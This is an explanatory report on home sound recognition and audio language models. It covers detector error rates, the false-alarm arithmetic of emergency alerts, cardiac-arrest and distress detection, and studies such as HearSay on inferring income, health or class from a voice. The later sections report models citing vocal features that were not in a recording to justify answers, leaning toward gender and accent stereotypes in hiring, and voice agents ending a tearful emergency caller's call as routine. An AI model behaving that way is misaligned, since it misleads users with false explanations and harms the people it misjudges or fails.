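Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are right. Recall is the share of real events that it catches. Write TP for true positives (alerts for real events), FP for false positives (alerts for nothing) and FN for false negatives (real events the detector missed). Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

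F1 is an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. If a test contains 100 breaking windows and a detector sends 120 alerts, 80 of them correct, its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.73. For systems that recognize many classes of sound, researchers often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so that rare sounds count as much as common ones.

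All three figures depend on the threshold. *Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks* (2019) instead uses average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. Google's early baseline averaged 0.314 across AudioSet's classes, compared with 0.005 for random guessing.

Precision also depends on how often the sound occurs, so test results mislead buyers. If the detector from the example were used in homes where windows broke a hundredth as often as in the test, it would still catch 80% of the breaks, but it would also send the same 40 false alerts, so its precision would fall from 67% to 2%.

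### Accuracy in real homes

The best results come from short, clean clips. A model in *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) scores about 93% on ESC-50, a set of 2,000 five-second clips, without training on its labels. The same model scores about 52% on FSD50K. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a clip in FSD50K can have several labels, but the gap is still a reason not to quote either number as the accuracy of sound recognition.

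*RealDESED* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2026) tests sound detection in conditions closer to ordinary life. For the study, 652 people recorded 5,710 scenes in their homes, mostly on phones, and annotators marked when each of 15 sounds began and ended. The best version of the team's detector scored 0.731 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding a sound at the right time and penalizes false alarms. Scores were high for long, steady sounds such as vacuum cleaners (0.97) and running water (0.93), and much lower for doors (0.51) and light switches (0.44).

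Even these recordings were easier than a real day at home. Each lasted well under a minute and contained no speech, and the target sounds were clearly audible. The annotated sounds filled about 78% of the audio, whereas a home can go for hours without any of them. So the score is a poor guide to how many false alarms a family would get in a quiet week.

Nicolaou and Efstratiou (2026), in *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities*, show how much a classifier's accuracy can vary from one home to the next. Their classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.798 across nine categories, such as cooking, eating and working, when it was trained and tested on data from a vacation home where one person lived for a week. They also asked volunteers to record themselves at home on their phones. When tested on a participant it had not been trained on, the classifier got 23% right among four activities, which is no better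 than guessing. It got 51% right on a second batch, but half of that batch was dishwashing, so a program that always answered "washing dishes" would have done as well.

This was a hard test for a fairly old type of classifier, with low-quality audio from only nine people in the first batch. A large company with recordings from thousands of homes could surely do better. But Amazon and Google give no accuracy figures on their help pages for sound detection, so buyers have to trust that their products do.

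Setting a detection threshold in advance can also cause errors. Chae and Son tested whether their system could identify which seconds of 11 real office recordings contained a sound made by a person. Given one second with such a sound and one without, it scored the first higher 87% of the time (an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance). Yet with the threshold fixed in advance, F1 was only 0.50. They conclude that each room needs its own calibration. In a home, that means either accepting more errors or having the device analyze more of the household's sound to adapt.

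### What a home reveals without words

Imagine a device that deletes all audio and every word, and keeps only labels and times. Here is part of an invented log from a one-bedroom apartment:

| Time | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 7:40 a.m. | Door, then nothing until evening |
| 6:45 p.m. | Running water, frying, dishes |
| 8:05 p.m. | Doorbell, footsteps, laughter |
| Wednesday, 1:30 a.m. | Coughing, toilet flushing |
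| 7:10 a.m. | Shower, then shower again |
| 7:40 a.m. | Door, then nothing until evening |

Someone could infer from the device's log that the tenant leaves at the same time each morning, cooks at home, probably had someone stay the night, and may be ill. A burglar would be interested in when the tenant leaves, and a jealous former partner in the overnight guest. The log also covers the guest, who never spoke to the device and may not have known about it.

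Researchers have shown that devices can make many of these inferences, with varying success. Chae and Son tried to detect whether anyone was home using data from six homes in Boulder, Colorado. The data contained only the changing loudness of the sound, so nobody could recognize a word or even a doorbell in it. Even so, with the time of day added, their model reached a modest AUC of 0.75. Every home was loudest in the ten minutes after an arrival and before a departure.

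Sound can also be used to count people in some settings. Chae and Son cite one study that counted up to ten people talking at once in simulated parties, and another that estimated crowding in hospital waiting rooms from non-speech sounds. In the vacation home, Nicolaou and Efstratiou's classifier recognized cooking with an F1 of 0.90 and eating with 0.81. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Audio Classification Systems* (Chhaglani, Gummeson and Shenoy, 2024) argues that protecting speech is not enough, and points to research on detecting flu-like illness in waiting rooms and Parkinson's disease from body sounds.

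Consumer products already use some of these signals. An Echo can respond to snoring, coughing or a crying baby by playing white noise or a lullaby, according to Reviewed. TechRadar's *How to set up and use Alexa sound detection* suggests having Alexa log a baby's crying in a calendar. Such a record is useful to tired parents, but it also shows when a family sleeps.

Individual mistakes matter less the longer a device listens. In the vacation home, the classifier labeled 70% of ten-second clips correctly, but taking the most common label over a whole activity raised accuracy to 81%. Similarly, a log can be accurate over a month even if it is wrong about one evening.

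Nicolaou and Efstratiou took up the problem through a project in three care homes, where residents and carers worried most that the microphones would record conversations. They therefore remove speech before any analysis. They acknowledge that this does not hide routines, because the system is meant to recognize activities. Whether that matters depends on who gets the result. For example, a resident may want her carer, but not her insurer, to know that she has stopped cooking.

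If the recipient needs only an alert, the device can delete the sound's label after sending the alert. For example, it can tell a deaf owner that someone is at the door without keeping a history of visitors.

### When nearly every alarm is false

So far, a mistake has meant a wrong entry in a log. It costs much more if the device calls for help. Consider an invented service that listens for emergencies in one million homes:

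- Ten real emergencies happen each day, and the service detects 95% of them, or 9.5 a day.
- Each home has one false alarm every 100 days, which makes 10,000 a day across all homes.
- Of about 10,010 daily alerts, 9.5 are real, or roughly one in 1,050.

This would be a very good detector. If it checked the sound every 2.5 seconds, it would make about 3.5 million checks per false alarm. But an average home would still have three or four false alarms a year, and only one emergency every 274 years. Perfect detection would add only half a real alert a day across all the homes. For half of the alerts to be real, each home could have only one false alarm in almost 290 years.

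Whether this is tolerable depends on what the device does next.

| Response | Cost of 10,000 false alarms a day | How it can fail in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the owner | People glance at their phones | The owner is asleep or is the person in trouble |
| Ask aloud in the room | Interruptions, some at night | An attacker can answer |
| Call a chosen contact | Worried relatives, who also learn something about the household | The contact does not pick up |
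| Call emergency services | Needless dispatches, some of them of armed police | Crews are busy with false alarms |

Doing these in sequence helps a great deal. Suppose the device first asks aloud whether everything is all right, and people cancel 98% of the false alarms, leaving 200 a day. If nobody cancels a real one, about one in 22 of the remaining alerts is real. If a relative then rules out 90% of the 200 false alarms, the proportion rises to about one in three, and calling an ambulance may be reasonable. Each check adds delay, which matters much more for a stopped heart than for a leaking pipe.

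Police already face the problem of false alarms with burglar alarms. CBS News' *Pittsburgh police to change burglar call response, saying "overwhelming majority" are false* reports that dispatchers there now try to verify alarms and give priority to those they can confirm. Owners pay a fee after two false alarms. One address had generated 81 calls. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a stricter policy, verified response, under which alarm companies must check any alarm other than a panic or duress alarm before they call the police. This exemption makes sense because a person who presses a panic button has already judged the situation, which a sound detector cannot do.

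### What consumer devices do

Current products mostly just notify the owner when they recognize a sound. The iPhone offers the same kind of alerts as the Apple Watch. According to Cult of Mac, the sounds the phone recognizes include crying babies, breaking glass, coughing and shouting. Owners can add their own appliance or doorbell by playing its sound five times. Apple has since extended the feature to cars, where drivers see an on-screen alert for sirens and horns.

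A false doorbell alert only sends someone to the door unnecessarily, so sound recognition can be useful without being very accurate. But Apple's *iPhone User Guide* tells people not to rely on it in emergencies or where they could be harmed, and Apple repeats the warning for its Vision Pro headset. The warning is honest, though an owner who cannot hear a smoke alarm may have few alternatives.

Amazon's Alexa Emergency Assist can alert owners to smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass, but the alerts are off by default. When an Echo recognizes one of these sounds, it sends the owner a notification with a recording. The owner can play the recording, listen live through the Echo, and decide whether to contact Amazon's Urgent Response service. Amazon stresses that this is not professional monitoring, and recommends a device in every room.

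Google offers detection of the same three sounds to subscribers in the United States. Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays* says the feature cannot contact emergency services on its own, though the owner can call them from the app.

Asking the owner to listen is a sensible check, since most people can tell a smoke alarm from a television. But it means that a feature that only needs to label a sound also produces a recording, which may include what a guest was saying. Google's devices provide good disclosure by announcing aloud when someone starts to listen live, and they limit listening to three minutes. However, Google applies the detection settings to the whole household, and members who dislike them can change only their own notifications.

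### Detecting cardiac arrest

The best argument for letting a device do more is that some emergencies leave the owner unable to respond. *Contactless cardiac arrest detection using smart devices* (Chan, Rea and colleagues, 2019) is about agonal breathing, the gasping that can occur when the heart stops and the brain runs short of oxygen. This gasping occurs in about half of the cardiac arrests reported to 911. Someone who collapses alone in a bedroom cannot say a wake word, but a speaker on the nightstand could pick up the gasps.

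The team took 236 clips of agonal breathing from 911 calls in the Seattle area. They played the clips through a loudspeaker at several distances, with background noise, and recorded them on an Echo and two phones to get 7,316 examples. For comparison, they used recordings of sleeping patients, including snoring and sleep apnea, and other bedroom sounds. Their software turned each 2.5 seconds of audio into a spectrogram and then an embedding, which a classifier labeled as agonal or not. It recognized 97.24% of the agonal clips and rejected 99.51% of the others.

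A classifier that correctly rejects more than 99% of sounds can still raise many false alarms when it runs all night. In 164 hours of sleep recordings from 35 people's homes, the classifier wrongly flagged 515 of 236,666 segments, or about three an hour. The team then added a filter based on the rhythm of agonal breathing. Requiring a second gasp 10 to 20 seconds after the first reduced the false positives to about three segments across all the recordings, and requiring a third eliminated them.

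This is a clever use of repetition, but 164 hours is a short test. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be about one a week per bedroom if false alarms come at random. Ruling out a rate above one per 100 nights would take about 300 nights without a false alarm. The software had also been trained on five minutes of audio from each of the 35 sleepers, and it was never tested during a live cardiac arrest.

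Chan and colleagues propose that the device process sound locally, store nothing, sound an alarm and give people a chance to cancel before it calls emergency services. This is close to the staged approach above, and it suits this emergency unusually well because the alarm will probably wake a snorer, who can then cancel the call, while an unconscious person will not cancel it.

The method would still miss the many arrests without agonal breathing. Partly for this reason, *Smartwatch based automatic detection of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* uses the pulse at the wrist instead. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, by van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, has since shown in one dying patient that a watch's sensors can provide the necessary signal. A watch has to be worn to work, but its pulse sensor collects nothing about visitors, so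 data minimization is a reason to prefer it wherever it works as well as a microphone.

### Flock's distress detection

Flock Safety sells license plate readers and gunshot-detecting microphones, which police use in public places. It is not a consumer company, but its attempt to detect human distress shows what happens when a similar system reports to the police and the people within earshot have not chosen it.

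The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned about the feature in October 2025, according to an article by the EFF's Matthew Guariglia that Techdirt republished. Flock first advertised that the microphones would detect "screaming", and later changed this to "distress". In July 2026, Flock announced that it was ending the pilot after "careful consideration and community consultation".

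Guariglia had campaigned against the feature and calls its end a victory. He argues that the feature could have sent armed police to every loud encounter on a street and would have broken eavesdropping laws in several states. He also cites a Chicago case in which a gunshot detection alert led police to shoot at children lighting fireworks.

He gives no error rate for distress detection, but the arithmetic of rare events applies here too. People scream on streets because of games, jokes, arguments and football results far more often than because of an assault. Unlike someone in a bedroom, a person on the street can't hear the device's question and cancel the alarm.

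Flock gave a new purpose to microphones that were already in place to detect gunshots. A home device's purpose could change in the same way. An iPhone already recognizes shouting, and only its software determines whether the alert goes to the owner or to someone else.

### Should a device report violence unasked?

A victim of domestic violence may be unable to reach a phone or too frightened to ask for help aloud. Most people would want a neighbor who heard blows and screams through the wall to call the police, and a smart speaker in the room would pick up the sounds more clearly. Supporters of automatic reporting can also argue that a company could hardly defend doing nothing when a reliable detector registered an assault.

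The closest evidence comes from laws that require professionals or others to report intimate partner violence. According to *Service Providers' Attitudes Toward Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, the aims of these laws include protecting victims, sparing them from having to report a partner themselves, and creating a record that a court can use. Critics argue that the laws take the decision to report away from victims and may deter them from seeking help.

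Studies conflict on whether mandatory reporting of intimate partner violence helps victims. Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025), in *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed 86 victims in Norway, and most of the 39 who had experienced a mandatory report said they were better off overall. In a small Kentucky study they cite, 75% of 24 participants said the same. But in a larger American study, which recruited through a domestic violence hotline, 51.2% of those who had experienced a report said it had made things much worse, and 11.9% said a little worse.

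The difference may be partly due to who took part. Nearly all the Norwegian participants had left the violent relationship, and they came to the study through shelters, the police and treatment services. People who call a hotline are more likely to still be in danger. The World Health Organization (WHO) does not recommend mandatory reporting, although Vølstad and colleagues cite a review that found no empirical support for the WHO's position.

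Even the favorable results don't transfer easily to a smart speaker. A nurse or shelter worker can talk to the victim in private, ask about children and weapons, and judge whether a report would help. Norwegian law also lets people prevent the violence by means other than calling the police. The duty applies only when someone believes that severe or persistent violence is certain or most likely to occur. An alert with a one in 1,050 chance of being real is far below that threshold. Sending police to the wrong home can also harm the people there, particularly in communities that have reason to fear the police.

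The danger is greatest when the abuser owns the device. He may have set it up, and he may know the password and receive its alerts. *A Domestic Violence Dystopia* describes how abusers use connected home devices to monitor, harass and threaten their victims from a distance. A notification that the speaker had detected screaming would warn him, and a saved clip could let him hear what she said. If the device placed a call, he might punish her for it even though she didn't make it.

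The safeguards that work for a cardiac arrest fail when the speaker detects abuse. If it asks aloud whether anyone needs help, the abuser can answer that everything is fine. Calling the police silently avoids this, but then nobody in the room can cancel a false alarm caused by a film.

On present evidence, consumer devices should not report suspected violence to the police unless someone asks them to. The case for responding to an explicit request is much stronger. A victim could choose a phrase in advance, along with the person it should alert, so that the device would respond to a deliberate signal, as a panic alarm does, instead of guessing what a scream means. To be safe, the feature would have to work without a spoken confirmation, a notification to the account owner or an entry in a shared activity feed, because any of these could reveal to the abuser that she had asked for help.

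## What audio language models infer from a voice

An audio language model accepts questions about a recording in ordinary words, unlike a sound recognizer, which only labels sounds such as a cough. If the phone on the café table had kept its audio, the owner could ask such a model where his friend grew up, whether she sounded ill or how much she earns, although she told him none of this. Models usually answer such questions. They identify a speaker's gender well and age and accent moderately well, but the evidence that they can recognize health, income or social class is much weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

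### From a recording to an answer

The model first has to put the recording into a form that it can combine with text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, set out the usual design. As in a wake-word detector, software measures the sound in short, overlapping windows. If the recording has *T* numbers, each window covers *w* of them and a new window starts every *h* numbers, the number of windows is

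*L*ₐ = ⌊(*T* − *w*) / *h*⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Ten seconds of speech contain 160,000 numbers, so windows of 400 numbers that start every 160 numbers give 998 windows.

A neural network, the encoder, turns these measurements into vectors, much like a sound recognizer's embeddings. A text component splits the written question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of the same length. The model then joins the two sets:

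*Z* = [φₐ(*x*ₐ) ∥ φₜ(*x*ₜ)]

Here *x*ₐ is the recording and *x*ₜ is the question. The encoder φₐ produces *L*ₐ vectors, and the text component φₜ produces *L*ₜ vectors, one per token. Each vector has *d* numbers. The sign ∥ means placing one set after the other, so *Z* is a sequence of *L*ₐ + *L*ₜ vectors. The language model uses *Z* and the answer so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

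This design doesn't separate what a person says from how she sounds. The vectors for the word "spring" can also reflect the friend's pitch, a hoarse throat and the espresso machine behind her. Deleting the recording doesn't remove this information if the vectors are kept. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tested vectors from encoders built for general sound tasks and found that they could reveal a speaker's identity and gender. The leak was largest for CLAP, which matches sounds to written descriptions, and smallest for the sound classifier YAMNet.

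Before about 2024, the language model inside a voice product received no sound, according to *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026). Separate software wrote out what the user said, and the model worked from that transcript. If someone says "I'm fine" through tears while a child coughs in the next room, the model in such a product receives only the words "I'm fine", without the tears, the accent or the cough.

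A transcript leaves out the sound of the voice, which protects privacy, though not completely. *SPARC* (2026) tested whether models could tell from transcripts alone that two speakers shared a trait. The models performed near chance on age group. On accent or dialect, GPT-5-mini reached an AUC of 0.77 even when the two speakers were discussing different topics, so word choice or grammar must reveal something about where people come from.

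### What HearSay tested

HearSay (January 2026) tests whether models infer private traits from how people sound. It contains 22,064 real audio clips and covers age, gender, accent, education, income, social class, weight and health. Most clips come from public lecture videos, and the labels come from speakers' official biographies and public records. The researchers discarded any label that their software had only inferred, and people checked the rest. Because weight and health change over time, the researchers used existing datasets for these traits. One has the recorded weights of 345 speakers, and the other provided 1,452 coughs, laughs, sighs and similar sounds with health labels.

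The team gave the clips to 13 models, told each model to judge only the sound of the voice, and asked about one trait at a time. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the answers with the labels. The team reported three measures:

- **Inference accuracy** is the share of all clips for which the model gave the right answer. A refusal counts as wrong.
- **Refusal rate** is the share of clips for which the model declined to answer.
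- **Blind bias** is how often a model names a particular category when the audio is empty. If a model answers "middle income" to silence 90% of the time, the same answer about a real voice means little.

The table compares accuracy with random guessing. The guessing rates for education, income, social class, weight and health come from *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reused some of the clips. The other three rates assume that HearSay's published examples include every category.

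| Trait | Random guessing | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models | GPT-4o-Audio refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 92.89% | 96.44% (MERaLiON) | 63.44% |
| Age | 25% | 30.51% | 50.32% (MiniCPM-o 2.6) | 25.87% |
| Accent | 14% | 25.90% | 54.05% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 54.35% |
| Education | 25% | 14.52% | 58.25% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) | 65.00% |
| Income | 33% | 25.87% | 61.19% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) | 94.17% |
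| Social class | 33% | 26.63% | 47.16% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 49.26% |
| Weight | 25% | 25.02% | 43.77% (Phi-4-Multimodal) | 100% |
| Health | 50% | 42.94% | 49.60% (MERaLiON) | 20.16% |

The gender result is the most solid and the least surprising, since people can usually tell a speaker's gender after a few words. For education, income, social class, weight and health, the open models on average did no better than guessing. Refusals explain part of this. MiniCPM-o 2.6, for example, declined 96% of the income questions. But refusals don't explain the health result, because several models almost never refused those questions and none of the 13 did better than chance.

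GPT-4o-Audio's refusals show that a company can get a model to decline questions about a speaker's personal traits, although it refused questions about weight and income much more often than questions about health. The original paper's appendix calls the model GPT-4o-mini-audio, so the paper's figures may be for a smaller version. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio refused 92% of weight questions and 98% of income questions, close to the original result.

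### Transcripts, reasoning and a privacy instruction

To check that the answers came from the voice, Wang, Lin and colleagues also gave models only the transcripts. Even the best model's accuracy then fell well below chance. This suggests that the voice matters, but less strongly than it seems to. Guessing would have scored about chance, so many of the transcript answers were probably some version of "I can't tell", which counts as wrong. The models could also use the speaker's words in the audio test. In one published example, a model cites the speaker's vocabulary and sentence structure as signs of a middle-class background, despite the instruction to ignore what people said.

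The team then asked models to reason step by step by describing the voice, connecting it to the trait, and then answering. Qwen3-Omni-Flash gained 7.0 percentage points on education, 10.8 on income and 22.1 on accent. Weaker models often got worse. Kimi-Audio lost 13.7 points on income and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 23.5 on weight.

Those losses are too large to be subtracted from the main results, where Kimi-Audio scored only 2% on income and Qwen2.5-Omni 19% on weight. The figures would fit if the main results already include step-by-step reasoning. The paper describes Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accent score as 4.5 times the earlier one, which matches a rise of 22.1 points to the 28.35% in the main results. In that case, the model's income score of 61.19% would be about 50% when it answers directly.

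The defense was a short instruction to respect privacy and avoid speculating about sensitive traits unless the task required it. Across six models, the average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income and from 5% to 58% for education, but only from 0.1% to 14% for accent. For gender, it stayed below 1%. The new instruction replaced one telling the models to act as voice profilers, and removing that may account for some of the improvement. A company that sells a listening device could easily add such an instruction, but it offers little protection against people who run an open model themselves, because they can leave it out.

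### How much the scores prove

Lecturers are an unusual sample because they are practiced speakers addressing an audience, with good microphones. None of this applies to the friend in the café, who is also talking over the noise of an espresso machine. Biographies seldom state a salary, so it is hard to know what separates low, middle and high income. A cough or a sigh is a poor substitute for ordinary speech when inferring health. In one published example, a model infers from a single deep sigh that someone is probably ill.

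The categories are broad, and the automated judge seems to have applied them loosely. The paper presents as a success an answer that puts an elderly speaker at 50 to 60 years old, though the model used the same words for someone in the next younger group. GPT-4o-Audio refused 63% of gender questions and got 4% right, so it was correct on about 12% of those it was counted as answering, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The most likely explanation is that the judge classed many evasive replies as wrong answers instead of refusals. If so, the model avoided guessing gender more often than its refusal rate indicates.

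Blind bias is another reason to doubt the income results. MERaLiON had the second-highest income score, 51.74%, well above guessing. But in the paper's tests, its answers to real voices followed almost the same pattern as its answers to silence. A model can score well this way if the answer it gives most often is also the most common label. Qwen3-Omni-Flash did change its answers when it received a voice, so its income score is better evidence, but one strong result among 13 models is still limited support. The paper's claim that audio beats guessing by 46.4% also relies on the best model for each trait, which nobody could have picked in advance.

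### Profiles from many clips

A wearable that records all day would give a model far more than one clip. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether models could build a profile from several recordings of the same person, including background sounds. It covered 12 traits, which were all of HearSay's except weight, plus occupation, marital status, habits, personality and social preferences.

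The AP² dataset contains 80 composite people, whom researchers assembled from public recordings and matched with voice-conversion software, and 40 characters from six recent American television dramas. The researchers' system, Gifts, pairs an audio language model with a text model that checks and combines its guesses. On the composite people, Gifts averaged 86.7 out of 100, with partial credit for near misses, compared with 76.9 for the best audio model alone.

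The team also asked 50 volunteers to profile three of the composite people, letting them replay the clips and use search engines. The volunteers averaged 67.3 and took about 35 minutes, while Gifts averaged 89.8 in about eight minutes. The speed may matter more for privacy than the accuracy, since few people would spend half an hour profiling a stranger, but software could profile everyone within earshot.

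The accuracy figures are hard to apply to real people. Experts selected many of the composite clips because the clips seemed typical of a trait, such as a certain occupation or habit. A high score therefore shows that the models make the same associations as the experts, but real people often don't fit those associations. Television clips have a similar problem, because writers and actors want the audience to recognize a character's class and personality quickly.

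More than 90% of the models' wrong guesses about income and social class were too high. When the team asked one model to explain its reasoning, the model changed a correct answer, Scottish, to American and cited details of pronunciation as evidence.

The team tried two defenses. Adding examples with deliberately mismatched traits to the models' prompts cut Gifts' average on the composite people from 86.7 to 58.3. Adding noise resembling speech sounds to the recordings cut it to 46.2. Both defenses have serious drawbacks. The noise also makes speech hard for people to understand, and it would ruin captions for a deaf owner. The mismatched examples make a model answer wrongly instead of declining, and a false profile can hurt the person it describes.

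### What newer models do

Gifts relied on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and HearSay tested models such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. Companies have since replaced all of these with stronger ones. In the best follow-up, Wang, Liu and colleagues put 2,345 of HearSay's questions to Gemini 3 Pro and other models. Gemini 3 Pro refused only 4% of them. When it answered, it was right about education 42% of the time, weight 42% and income 46%, all somewhat above guessing. On health (43%) and social class (27%), it was still below guessing. Even on the traits where it beat guessing, it was wrong far too often for anyone to rely on its answer about a particular person.

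Gemini 3 Pro was better at simpler questions. It distinguished native from non-native accents 90% of the time, compared with 98.5% for people, and sorted speakers into three age groups 76% of the time, compared with 95% for people. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) also found that accuracy differed by trait in a different set of models. Most classified gender accurately but often misclassified age, especially for elderly speakers.

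A service may want to know from a voice whether it is talking to a child. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* compared age estimates from audio with estimates from transcripts of the same speech. Audio moved the estimates toward the correct age by 2.2 years for Gemini, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 7.0 for Nemotron, but the models still made too many errors to reliably tell whether a speaker was under 13 or under 18.

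Models rely on the voice much less when the words suggest a different answer. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, June 2026) used five synthetic voices with different accents to read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Human listeners chose the right accent in 19 of 25 attempts. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 was right in at most one of 15 attempts for each voice. It tended to name the country in the passage, and it justified its answers by citing vocal features that were not in the recording. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did much better with the Indian, Australian and French accents but never recognized the Mandarin one.

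The team then had four mature voices read lines written for a small child. GPT Realtime 2 estimated a child's age in all 40 attempts, despite instructions to go by the voice if it conflicted with the words. The scripts were extreme and designed to mislead, but the result shows why a model's explanation is poor evidence that it detected anything in the voice. Public tests of this kind trail the newest models by some months, so today's best systems may be more accurate.

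### When the answer is wrong

A wrong inference can do as much damage as a right one, even though it doesn't expose anything the person kept to herself, because people may act on it as if it were true. Suppose the owner's notes say that his friend is probably ill, and he tells someone at her company. Her manager might then hesitate to promote her. She can't correct a note she doesn't know about, and if she does find out, the obvious way to refute it is to discuss her actual health.

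Audio language models will misjudge some people more often than others. *What the Waveform Knows* (2026) points out that pitch, speed and pauses vary with language, dialect and the speaker's body. A system trained mostly on one group can therefore misjudge everyone else. The paper argues that no system should produce a deception score from speech features alone. This is sensible because a long pause might only mean that someone is speaking a second language.

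Models can also treat people differently because of their voices without stating any inference. Wang, Liu and colleagues had two voices read identical job qualifications and asked models who was more suitable. Gemini 3 Flash's choices leaned significantly toward stereotypes about gender, accent and emotional delivery. The test pushed models to choose, and adding a neutral option reduced the bias without removing it. *RedVox* (2026) found smaller differences on the whole. It reports a statistically significant bias against non-native English speakers in six of eight models, but the effect was negligible in most of them and medium-sized in GPT Realtime 2.

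Errors in these inferences don't make people anonymous. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) used dedicated classifiers to infer speakers' traits, including gender, age, accent and profession. The inferences were often wrong, except for gender, but 31.9% of speakers still had a combination of inferred traits that nobody else in the dataset had, compared with 38.9% using true traits. Laws on voiceprints may not help, since they mainly cover identifying a person, and a guess about income need not identify anyone.

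### What she said and how she sounded

The owner's notes might record that the friend said she will leave her job in the spring, that her voice was hoarse, and that she is ill. Anyone with the recording can check what she said, and most listeners could say whether they agree that she sounded hoarse. The illness is a guess, since she may be hoarse from shouting at a football match. A summary can easily blur these differences. For example, "She is ill and will leave her job in the spring" reads as though she said both.

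Contextual integrity helps explain what is wrong with that sentence. The friend chose to tell the owner about her job, in a conversation between the two of them. The device itself produced the information about her health, which she had never shared with him on any terms.

A model should still consider how people sound. A deaf owner may need to know that a friend was crying or being sarcastic, and a child who asks how to use a power drill should get a different answer from an adult. *AURAL* (2026), which describes a training dataset for speech models, takes the reasonable approach of letting the dataset's written reasoning describe how a voice sounds where that affects the response. For example, a child's voice can call for simpler wording. The reasoning leaves out conclusions about illness, lasting personality traits and social status.

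Describing how someone speaks, for example with a caption reading "crying", can also be safer than leaving the model to decide how to respond, because it lets a person judge. Bartelds and colleagues had four voice systems play an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call. The caller insisted through tears that everything was fine. All four systems ended the call as routine every time, although three reliably recognized the distress when asked about it directly.

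The distinction between what a person said and what a device guessed from her voice matters most once the audio is gone. If a device deletes a recording of its owner's friend but keeps the note "she is ill", neither the owner nor the friend can find out later that the only evidence was a hoarse voice. A device that uses a guessed trait to phrase a reply should therefore discard the guess along with the audio. If the owner asks how much his friend earns, the device should report what she said about her salary or tell him that she didn't mention it.

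## Removing speech and identity before audio is analyzed

A sensor that logs how often a person cooks needs the sound of the frying pan, but its microphone also picks up anything she says at the stove. Engineers can try to remove her words, and whatever makes her voice recognizable, before the device stores or sends any sound. If they succeeded completely, no later model could transcribe her speech or guess her income. But voices and household sounds overlap in time and frequency, so removing one tends to damage the other.

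Researchers measure both how well a classifier still recognizes activities and how much speech an eavesdropper could recover. Doing well on only one measure is easy, since discarding all the audio would protect speech completely but leave the classifier nothing to analyze. Speech recovery is harder to measure than accuracy because it depends on how much effort the eavesdropper makes.

### Recording less sound

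Some older methods changed what the microphone records. Most of the information in speech lies between about 300 and 8,000 Hz. In *PrivacyMic*, Iravantchi, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) built a microphone that works above that range. An analog circuit filters out everything below 8,000 or 16,000 Hz before the sound is digitized, so an intruder who takes over the software can't recover the speech.

The method works because many household objects give off ultrasound, which people can't hear. The team recorded 127 objects, including faucets, blenders and light bulbs. Removing the speech frequencies from audible sound cut recognition accuracy from 89.9% to 50.5%, but adding ultrasound brought it back to 90.3%. The finished prototype was at least 95% accurate in a kitchen, a bathroom and an office, though it only had to recognize three objects in each, and the team trained and tested it in the same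 rooms.

Eight graduate students listened to filtered recordings of someone reading aloud, and none could make out a word. One still recognized the rhythm of speech, even with everything below 16,000 Hz removed. Iravantchi and colleagues warned that software might one day recover more from such filtered audio than a listener can.

The ultrasonic microphone also has practical drawbacks. It requires special hardware and can't take voice commands while the filter is on. It would also detect smoke alarms poorly, because most have a main tone around 3,000 Hz, in the middle of the speech range.

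Another approach is to measure the sound less often. A microphone that takes *n* measurements a second can represent only frequencies up to *n*/2. *SAMoSA* (Mollyn, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) reduced a smartwatch's rate from 16,000 measurements a second to 1,000, which leaves frequencies up to 500 Hz, and used the watch's motion sensor to make up for the lost detail. For example, brushing teeth and washing hands both sound like running water, but the wrist moves differently.

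With sound and motion together, the system recognized 26 activities with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for full-rate sound alone. People who tried to transcribe speech at the low rate got about 96% of the words wrong. But for the 92.2% result, the system was given the start and end of each activity and the kind of room. When it had to determine these itself, accuracy fell to 69.7%. The system also analyzed sound only after detecting movement, so it could miss an alarm clock.

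Low sampling rates have a subtler problem. The team simply kept one measurement in 16 and discarded the rest. Unless a filter removes the high frequencies first, they reappear as lower ones, so a 1,900 Hz tone turns up at 100 Hz. The result is mostly noise to a listener, but software may be able to use it. *Revisiting the Privacy of Low-Frequency Speech Signals* (2025) compares how well speech recognizers do on low-rate audio with and without such a filter.

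### Switching off when someone speaks

A device with an ordinary microphone can stop recording whenever it detects speech. Nicolaou and Efstratiou came to this problem through a care-home project that used microphones for 12 months to assess how residents with dementia walked and how likely they were to fall. The project stopped recording whenever anyone spoke, to reassure residents and carers.

Switching off when speech is detected doesn't work well if a resident has a radio on. The detector responds to the presenter as it would to the resident, so the system can miss large parts of the day. Monitoring would therefore least benefit the residents who listen to the radio most often. The detector also sometimes misses quiet speech and lets the words through.

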